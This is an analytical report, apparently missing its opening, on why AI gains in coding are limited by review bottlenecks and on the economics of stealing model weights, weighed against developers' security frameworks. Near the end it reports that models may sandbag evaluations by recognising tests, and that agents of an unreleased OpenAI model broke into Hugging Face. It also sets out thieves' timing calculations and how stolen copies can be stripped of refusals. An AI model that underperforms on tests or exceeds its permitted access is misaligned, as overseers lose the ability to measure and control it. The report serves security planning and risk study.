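AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the first row but not the last. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period. To gauge this effect, the researchers ran the same comparison for Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if busy periods caused that entire rise, most of the 109% would remain.

One result looks like a jump. Among people who adopted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in its first three weeks, the gain in commits levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the company's best models. It rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, shortly before Karpathy changed his habits. Demirer and colleagues think better models explain this rise better than practice does, because early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such increase. But the data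 end in December, so they cover only about a month of Opus 4.5, and more commits don't necessarily mean a similar increase in finished software.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may not have time for more apps.

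### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged into the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company reached its target only in the tenth month.

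Developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI, and about 1.5 times as much as before once they became heavy users. Both figures are relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. The top quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though part of this gap may exist because productive people find more uses for AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't raise their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

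He and colleagues looked for jumps after the releases of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found no significant extra gain for AI users after any of them. They compared users with non-users in the same company, and by the last release only 36 developers still worked without AI. Any gain that reached everybody in the same month would also cancel out. These limits may explain why the result seems to contradict the GitHub data. Part of the company's increase did reach everybody at once, in early 2026. Better models, automated review or the approaching deadline could have caused it.

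AI's share of the work grew much faster than the amount of work. The share of the company's pull requests labeled "created by AI" rose from almost none to about 90%, and the steepest rise came after Opus 4.5. The company handed most of its programming to agents within months, but its output took ten months to double.

Reviewing was the main obstacle. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Software took over much of the reviewing, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but that measure misses faults nobody has found yet.

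Other organisations also seem to be relaxing human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source projects from AI developers and other large organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and that share hardly changed. For a highly automated group that the paper calls "fleet operators", the share reviewed by people fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30%.

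### Why one fast step does not speed up the whole job

Suppose a code change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, and a developer who does both works 40 hours a week.

| Human time to write | Human time to review | Changes per week |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 8 |
| 24 minutes | 1 hour | 29 |
| none | 1 hour | 40 |
| none | 6 minutes | 400 |
| none | none | as many as the computing budget allows |

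If a developer spends 80% of their time writing code and 20% reviewing it, writing ten times faster multiplies output by 3.6. Even infinitely fast writing would multiply output by only five, and raising it further would require faster review. If a new model made writing another hundred times faster for a developer who already writes ten times faster, output would rise by only about 40%.

Economists call such a step a weak link. Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, an accident that Conversable Economist (2026) also uses as an illustration. In its simplest form,

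output = *B* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ,

where *B* is the value of a perfect product and each *q* is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1. The formula resembles the earlier one for chained steps, but here different people and machines can do the tasks. One task at zero makes the whole product worthless, however good the others are.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker whose task goes to a machine has more time for the remaining tasks. Suppose a product requires two tasks, its value is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other, and a worker's quality at each equals the share of the week spent on it. A worker who spends half the week on each produces a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first task at a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend the whole week on the second and reach a quality of 1, which raises the value to 0.4. The firm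 gains even though the machine is worse at its task than the worker was. But the firm should not use the machine at all until its quality passes 0.25.

Demirer and colleagues estimated how strongly later stages hold back software production. Their key number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At zero, production needs the inputs in fixed proportions. At one or above, plenty of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Their estimate is 0.25. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

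(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

In a very simple model fitted to the autocomplete figures, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 43%, and ten times as much code raises it by 59%. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more. It would raise releases, which come five stages after lines of code, by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by more than that because they also help with the later stages. Because the model is so simple, the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

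Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of output, and nothing else changed, total output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ at one half, infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output. Mental work that people could do at a computer might be a third of the economy. Automating all of it would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple output if σ is 0.75. Much of the disagreement over how far a jump in AI would spread is about the value of σ, which may change as firms reorganise around AI.

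### When AI takes over the last human step

In the last row of the table of code changes, human time no longer limits output. If AI could review its own code reliably and each change cost $20 in computing, $20,000 a week would buy 1,000 changes, 25 times as many as one full-time reviewer could approve. The improvement that made this possible might look small on a benchmark, such as a rise from 98% to 99.5% in the share of faults that AI reviewers catch, but it would matter more than the much larger earlier improvements in writing code.

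AI can also cut human work abruptly while a person still checks the result. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that lets AI do several steps in a row and has a person check only the last one. Each extra step in the chain saves a check but makes failure more likely. For example, a report has three steps that take two hours each by hand, and checking a result takes one hour, whether AI did one step or all three. If a result is bad, AI tries again and the person checks again. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, the fewest human hours the report needs are:

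| AI's success rate per step | Best arrangement | Average human time |
|---|---|---|
| below 50% | do everything by hand | 6 hours |
| 60% | AI does two steps, then one, with two checks | 4.4 hours |
| 70% | AI does all three steps, with one check | 2.9 hours |
| 90% | AI does all three steps, with one check | 1.4 hours |

Improving from 20% to 50% saves no work, but improving from 50% to 70% saves half of it. The same AI would save less if the steps it does well were scattered among steps that only people could do, because each break in the chain would need a separate check. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* finds, in data on business processes and occupations, that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other. This supports the idea of chains but doesn't show that any firm's output has jumped.

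Even in this model, output doesn't jump when the firm changes its arrangement, because a firm at the break-even point, like a user at the usefulness bar, gains nothing by switching. Jones and Tonetti say the same about automation in general, where the benefit comes afterwards, from relying on machines that improve faster than people. Output jumps only if a new AI model takes the firm well past the break-even point at once, or if the firm is already well past it when it switches.

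Jones and Tonetti find that economic growth explodes only if machines take over every task. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether that eventually happens or people always have to do a few tasks. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, their equations give infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Steady growth statistics are therefore poor evidence that no abrupt change is coming.

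Bayesian Investor (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and so expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes weak links. Past data can't show which camp is right, because they come from a time when every production process still needed people for at least one step.

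A jump in AI ability should therefore have little effect on output where the next step needs scarce human time, a slow physical process or permission, or where customers don't want more of the product. The effect can be abrupt where AI already does every step but one and then becomes able to do the last one, provided that computing is available and mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Most companies meet only some of these conditions, but translating Bun met most of them, because tests checked the work and nobody had to find customers for the result.

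### What averages can miss about a small group

A few people could gain enormously from a new model without changing an average by much. The main estimates by He and colleagues are based on 564 of the developers. If one of those had suddenly become ten times as productive, the average would have risen by 1.6%, which is too little to notice among ordinary monthly changes. The effect would be undetectable in an average for a whole industry.

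The most capable users are the most likely to be missing from the data. METR's second trial lost many of the most enthusiastic adopters. Demirer and colleagues could study only public projects and had no data on software that organisations write for their own use. Their method identified just 24% of the people using autonomous agents, according to GitHub's internal records. A state programme that used AI to break into foreign networks would publish no code and release no apps, so none of its work would appear in these statistics.

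Such a programme could also avoid many of the delays that companies face. It wouldn't need customers or a place in an app store. It could buy computing power on a large scale, give its agents access to everything they need and accept failures that would ruin a business. If it needed AI for only one task, it would benefit as soon as AI could do that task, even if the average company saw no change for years. It would still have weak links of its own, such as a shortage of skilled staff, secrecy rules that keep colleagues from sharing information, and any work that has to happen in a laboratory.

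Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because a chain fails when any one link breaks. He gives the examples of hacking the financial system or a virology lab. Suppose an attacker needs to break only one of a target's ten independent defences. With a 5% chance against each, the attacker has a 40% chance of breaking at least one. With a 20% chance against each, that rises to 89%. Exploiting a single flaw can still take many steps, as in AISI's 32-step exercise.

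## What a hidden threshold means for the date of a weight theft

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a copy of the model as it was on the day of the theft. The developer keeps building better models, but the copy improves only if the thief works on it. If AI becomes able to do some dangerous job at a particular point, a copy taken shortly before that point could be far less useful than one taken shortly after.

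### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, describes weights as the product of everything that makes an advanced model hard to build, including chips, data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a model, someone who has its weights needs only its architecture (the layout of the network) and enough computing power to run it. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

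Running a model costs little compared with training it. One attempt at "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and a limit of 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A thousand attempts would cost about $85,000 at that price, although a thief would have to obtain its own chips.

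A developer can monitor its customers, ban them and withdraw a model, but it loses these controls over a stolen copy. The thief can also train the copy to stop refusing harmful requests. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* briefly lists possible motives, including this kind of misuse. Banerjee sees little commercial value in theft, because a thief could not undercut the developer's prices and other states would have little reason to pay for a model only a few months ahead of the free ones. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

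Every copy loses value as the techniques for building models improve. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report. At that rate, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost about $25 million to match two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A thief who gets only the weights can learn some of the techniques behind the model from them, but still lacks most of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

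### Steady value or a usefulness bar

Suppose a spy agency wants help with many kinds of work, in tasks that would take a person anywhere from one minute to about a month. The tasks are spread evenly across doublings in length, so as many take one to two hours as take two to four. On the half-life model, a stolen copy with a time horizon of 12 hours would complete about 69% of them. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a copy stolen three months later would complete about 75%, and waiting another three months would add about six points more. A later copy is therefore always somewhat better, but there is no date at which its usefulness to the agency suddenly jumps.

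Suppose a criminal group needs AI for one particular operation, and a failure would expose the group and lose it nine times what a success would bring. The group needs a success rate above 90% to gain on average. A copy that succeeds half the time is useless to it, and so is one stolen three months later, which succeeds 68% of the time. A copy stolen about ten months after the first would just reach 90%.

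Even then, the value is zero at the bar and rises gradually. A copy taken three months after the bar is crossed would succeed 94% of the time and bring the group, on average, about 43% of the value of a success. On the half-life model, delaying the theft by a week never turns a worthless copy into a very valuable one.

The value of stolen weights can jump when a developer finishes a much better model. Claude Mythos Preview could sometimes finish AISI's 32-step network takeover exercise and Opus 4.6 could not, so a thief who wanted to take over similar networks would have gained far more from stealing Mythos Preview. The important date for the thief is when the new weights first exist on the developer's servers, which is before customers get access to the model.

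### What a three-month delay is worth

Suppose a thief wants AI for a task on which the developer's current model succeeds half the time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or 1.78, in three months. The success rate then rises to 2^(−1/1.78), or 68%, under the half-life model. It would rise to only 61% under Ord's revised curve, where the risk of failure falls during a task.

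The gain changes a lot if the thief must complete ten such tasks in a row, and again if the thief can check each result and retry. The table's figures are for independent attempts and checks that catch every failure.

| What the thief needs | Copy taken now | Copy taken three months later | Waiting pays if the later theft's chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one try | 50% | 68% | 74% |
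| Ten tasks, one try each | 0.1% | 2.0% | 5% |
| Ten tasks, up to three tries each | 26% | 71% | 37% |
| Ten tasks, up to ten tries each | 99.0% | 99.99% | 99% |

The last column applies to a thief who could succeed today but can steal only once. Waiting is the better choice if the value of the later copy, multiplied by the chance of still being able to steal it, exceeds the value of a copy today. If value is proportional to the chance of success, a thief with one task should wait only if the later theft has at least a 74% chance of working. A thief who needs ten tasks in a row and can't check any of them should wait even if that chance is just over 5%. This calculation leaves out the three months of use lost by waiting.

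Without checks, the delay multiplies the chance of completing all ten tasks by 21, but both copies still almost always fail. With three tries per task, the delay turns an operation that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. With ten tries, the earlier copy is already good enough, and the later one mainly saves computing by needing about 15 attempts on average instead of 20.

Being able to check results, and so retry failed tasks, also changes when a model becomes useful. With one try per task, the ten-task operation reaches an even chance of success about 12 months after the first model that can do one task half the time. With three tries, it reaches an even chance about six weeks after that model, and with ten tries it would have done so almost four months before. The dates for one try and ten tries are therefore almost 16 months apart for the same series of models.

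These figures are inferred from Ord's model, which researchers fitted to averages over mostly software tasks. They don't measure any real theft. Retrying is also riskier in a real attack than in a test. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, but a failed attempt on a real network may lead its owner to fix the weakness.

### How far behind the free models are

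Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it without supervision. A stolen model is therefore valuable only as far as it outperforms the best open-weight model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on an index that combines several benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index for early 2026.

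If free models lag record-setting ones by three months, a free model will match a copy stolen on release day about three months after the theft. If the thief takes the model two months before its release, the advantage lasts two months longer. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, the free DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched it by December. Raschka notes that companies may reach a score privately before any public model does, so free models probably lag the best unreleased models by more than 93 days.

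The lag also seems longer for the kind of work a thief might want. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short security tasks. On longer network exercises, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. In one of these exercises, "The Last Ones", it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the results from the long exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a later version.

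Public benchmarks may make the free models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on those with public data but 8 to 10 months on those with private data. One possible reason is that developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

Even a lag of a few months can make a large difference to a long operation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models trail by about 4.4 months, which means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Under the half-life model, if a stolen copy of the best closed model completes a task half the time, an open model would complete it 30% of the time. With ten such tasks in a row and up to three tries at each, the stolen copy would finish the operation 26% of the time and the open model 1.5% of the time.

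Mozilla estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models, so open models would catch up in about 11 months if both trends held. But the estimate for the leading models based on METR's newer tasks is 3.6 months, and at that pace the gap would not close.

A lag measured on an index doesn't show when an open model will pass a particular threshold. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Interconnects AI describes open models as always catching up, because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks. Someone who steals a closed model for one of those newer abilities might therefore keep an advantage over open models for longer than the average lag.

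Free models are already good enough for some jobs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A criminal who wants only attacks of this kind doesn't need to steal a model, although a better one might be cheaper or faster.

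### Improving a copy after the theft

A thief who steals a model just before it becomes useful for some job may be able to close the gap without another theft, most simply by running the model with a larger computing budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on security tasks with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the pace the study measured for newer models.

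In the worked example, a budget increase with that effect would raise the success rate on the single task from 50% to 81%, which is more than the thief would gain by waiting three months. A larger budget would also improve the later copy, so the thief could still benefit from waiting. But a copy that seems too weak when it is stolen may prove strong enough once the thief learns how to run it.

The thief can also add tools and train the model further. Training to reason before answering made DeepSeek's model far better at Sinha and colleagues' adding task, and anyone with a strong model's weights and enough expertise could try similar training. A competing AI company could probably do this much better than a criminal group. Tillman expects better methods for using very large budgets, and if developers publish them, a thief could apply some of them to a model stolen earlier.

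These improvements need chips, so thieves with few chips will gain less from them. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that a terrorist group would struggle to pay for much use of an expensive stolen model. Even if a state stole one, a country with more chips and electricity might get more out of its own models. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) similarly argued that securing weights matters less when performance depends on the computing power used to run a model. The later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), softened the claim about open-weight models to "somewhat lower the importance".

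The argument is more convincing for large research programmes than for single attacks. Replacing thousands of researchers takes a great many chips, so a thief with a tenth of the developer's computing power would fall behind even with the same model. But a group trying to break into one network might need only a few hundred attempts at $85 each.

### Steal now or wait: the theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence believes it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten security. China's leaders therefore face a difficult choice between stealing the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one that they might not be able to reach.

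They wait and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails, because it started too late and had infiltrated the wrong places. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI speeds up its research on algorithms by growing amounts:

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best model | Research speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
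| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |

The scenario doesn't calculate the value of waiting, but it can be estimated from these numbers. Suppose a stolen copy never improves and the thief has enough chips to get its full effect. A copy of Agent-1 stolen in June 2026 would give China seven extra months of research progress by August 2027 (14 months at half a month extra each). A copy of Agent-2 stolen in February 2027 would give it 12 extra months by the same date (six months at two extra each). Waiting would therefore be the better choice if the later theft were more than 58% as likely to succeed as the earlier one.

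In *AI 2027*, a thief with one chance would have reason to wait even without a hidden threshold. Research speed rises in several steps, and the thief would prefer a later model even if the rise were smooth. The scenario does include a dramatic threshold a month after the theft, when Agent-3 becomes better at programming than any human. But research speed initially rises only from 3 to 4 times normal, because computing power and other kinds of work still limit OpenBrain. So a thief who just missed that threshold would at first have lost less than the milestone suggests.

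DeepCent also keeps training its stolen copy of Agent-2, and by August its AI speeds up research tenfold. OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 25-fold by then, and DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, puts China about six months behind before the theft, and in August it is two months behind. China has also stolen research secrets and brought its AI work together in one place, so the stolen weights account for only part of that gain.

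*AI 2027* is a reasoned story, and its numbers are guesses. Its strongest assumption about the theft is that China probably gets only one chance. Banerjee also thinks an attacker might have "one chance", but wouldn't be surprised if there were many, because security is hard. A thief with lasting access could copy each new model as it appears, and the risk of discovery would be the only reason to wait. Better security would make waiting riskier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), for example, describes data centres designed to resist the most capable states and says developers could build them now.

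How quickly a stolen model loses value also depends on what the thief wants it for. In a race to build better AI, it loses value every month as the victim makes progress. For an attack on a third party, the copy stays as capable as it was on the day of the theft, and it loses value only as defenders fix weaknesses or free models become able to do the same job. A company that uses a newer model to repair its own software may therefore reduce the danger it faces from an old stolen copy.

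### Forecasting the useful date

Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of emergent abilities suggests that some threshold crossings are predictable. If a jump in completed operations comes from a steady rise in accuracy on each part, the developer and the thief can track that accuracy and estimate when the operation will start to work. The estimate can help the developer decide when it needs stronger security and the thief decide how long to wait.

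Forecasts of this kind can still be wrong by months. The chance of completing the ten-task operation without checks rises from almost zero to 50% over 3.3 doublings. That takes 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, but 18 months at the 5.5 months Mozilla estimates for closed models.

The date of a theft also matters when the metric is smooth. If the thief attempts all ten tasks separately, the average number completed rises from 5.0 to 9.3 over those 12 months, while the chance of completing all ten rises from 0.1% to 50%. Progress looks gradual and predictable by the first measure, but a thief who needs all ten tasks gains much more from the later copy.

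The developer can test a model before its release, while outsiders normally have to wait until they can buy access. But the thief can prepare by building the tools for an operation, running them on a free open-weight model and seeing which steps fail. If that model already completes nine steps out of ten, a slightly better stolen model may be enough to finish the operation, and the thief can swap in the stolen weights as soon as it has them.

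The developer usually doesn't know what the thief wants to do, how many attempts the thief can make or how much the thief would lose by failing. In the worked example, changing only the number of attempts moved the date when the model became useful by almost 16 months. A developer could predict its own model's accuracy correctly and still be wrong by more than a year about when a stolen copy would become useful to a particular thief.

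## How much warning defenders would have

A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist on the developer's servers, so protections have to be ready before the developer finishes a dangerous model. Some protections take weeks to install and others take years, and the developer needs to foresee a dangerous capability at least that far ahead.

### RAND's security levels

RAND defined five security levels in its 2024 report, according to the attackers a developer could probably stop.

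| Level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | routine operations by the leading state agencies |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

According to SecurityWeek, RAND suggested that the measures needed for SL5, the highest security level, could take five years, partly because they include new hardware that keeps weights encrypted except while chips are processing them. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Its 2026 report was more optimistic, but that report was about data centres for running finished models, and researchers also work with the weights of models still in development.

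*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an IFP essay by Nevo, proposes a government-led effort to make SL5 available within two to three years. Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, wants progress on hardware, software, staff, facilities and security operations. Developers can change software controls quickly, but they have to plan new buildings and special chips years ahead.

### How companies tie security to capability

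Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (updated April 2026) recommends a security level (SL) for each of several "critical capability levels". It recommends SL2, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, for models that could greatly assist severe cyberattacks or help people with modest resources build weapons capable of mass harm. It recommends SL3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

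Google's safety margin is an alert threshold meant to warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the critical level is a time horizon of 100 hours and assessments are six months apart. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 3.2-fold between assessments, so the alert has to go off at about 31 hours. Google says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. But this margin only covers the time until the next assessment, and building the defences may take much longer.

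Google can continue even if a model reaches a critical level before the recommended security is ready, as long as it judges its existing security adequate. It might judge it adequate because other companies protect similar models no better.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can, for example, carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI then requires stronger security controls. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal. At that level, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

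OpenAI gets its margin by reading the evidence cautiously. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*.

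Anthropic gave up its fixed safety levels in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could automate AI research or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its current protections, which it introduced in 2025 to secure model weights against non-state attackers, and plans research into much stronger security.

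Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. If it is about to build a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses that lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if the recommendations describe what safety requires, doing less is insufficient by definition.

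An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one field weren't designed to establish this margin and that its methods couldn't predict such margins confidently (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra updates for some models that pose significantly greater risks.

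### The warning OpenAI had for Astra

OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, after a few days of tests on the unreleased Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical.

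The two thresholds were therefore about six months apart. To finish a five-year security project by August 2026, OpenAI would have had to start in August 2021, more than a year before it released ChatGPT. A two-and-a-half-year project would have had to start in early 2024.

OpenAI strengthened some controls within weeks, but it delayed model development to do so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after agents running another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The largest planned training run was on hold until August 28, and much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI moved it to more secure systems. Most of the new measures isolated the models and monitored their actions. Better protection of the weights was only one of the measures, so the episode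 doesn't show that a company can install full protection against theft in a few weeks.

### Calculating the warning time

To estimate the warning time, a developer has to choose a dangerous task and a measure that improves smoothly, such as the time horizon. It then fits a trend, estimates the horizon at which a model would become useful for the task, and subtracts the time needed to install protection:

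warning = *d* × log₂(*T*\*/*T*) − *I*,

where *T* is the horizon today, *T*\* is the horizon at the usefulness bar, *d* is the doubling time and *I* is the installation time. The logarithm gives the number of doublings left.

If the task would take an expert 40 hours and a thief needs a 90% chance of success, the horizon has to reach 40/0.152, or 263 hours, under Ord's half-life model. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Growing from 16 to 263 hours takes 4.04 doublings, or 14.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

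The 95% confidence interval for that horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours. The crossing is 17.8 months away if the true figure was 8.5 hours, and 8.1 months away if it was 55 hours. The uncertainty in this one measurement therefore changes the warning time by almost ten months. The table subtracts four possible installation times, and a negative number means the protection arrives too late.

| Time needed to install protection | Horizon of 8.5 hours | Horizon of 16 hours | Horizon of 55 hours |
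|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | −4 months |
| 2.5 years | −12 months | −15 months | −22 months |
| 5 years | −42 months | −45 months | −52 months |

A developer that needs six months has enough time wherever Mythos Preview falls in the interval, but if it is at the top, the developer has to start within two months. A developer that needs a year can't tell whether it will finish in time. The longer projects would be late even if Mythos Preview were at the bottom of the interval.

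The pace of the trend is also uncertain. With the 5.5-month doubling time that Mozilla estimated for closed models, the central estimate rises from 14.5 months to 22. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the estimate would fall to about 12.5 months.

In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". It aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. If its AI reached that capability in February, those improvements would be up to five months late, though the company hopes to meet its targets early.

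### Why the estimate can fail

Developers can run out of hard tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much harder a test the model could pass, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. METR's interval is so wide because of a similar shortage of hard tests.

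Harder tests can take too long to be useful. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced its new policy that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. If a study takes nine months and horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon grows more than fivefold during the study.

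Testing with a small computing budget also makes the crossing seem further away. At the current pace, a developer would overestimate its warning by ten months if it relied on AISI's cybersecurity horizon at 2.5 million tokens instead of the one at 50 million. Google and OpenAI both say they try to draw out a model's full ability, but neither can test every method a thief might invent. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

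Models may also recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. If sandbagging halved the measured horizon, the developer would overestimate its warning by one doubling time, or 3.6 months. The error could grow if only newer models did this, because the trend would also look flatter. OpenAI proposes finding a way around the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's real performance. An upper bound would reduce the risk of overestimating the warning, but it wouldn't make the estimate more precise.

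The most dangerous model is often one that the public can't use yet. Google has to do its full assessment before it first releases a model outside the company, though it also runs tests during development. OpenAI tests every covered model before release and can test earlier if it expects severe risks. A thief might steal the weights before either company finishes its assessment. Banks, power companies and others that could be attacked with a stolen model have even less warning if they see only released models. If the developer has a model for two months before releasing it, these defenders lose two of the 14.5 months in the example.

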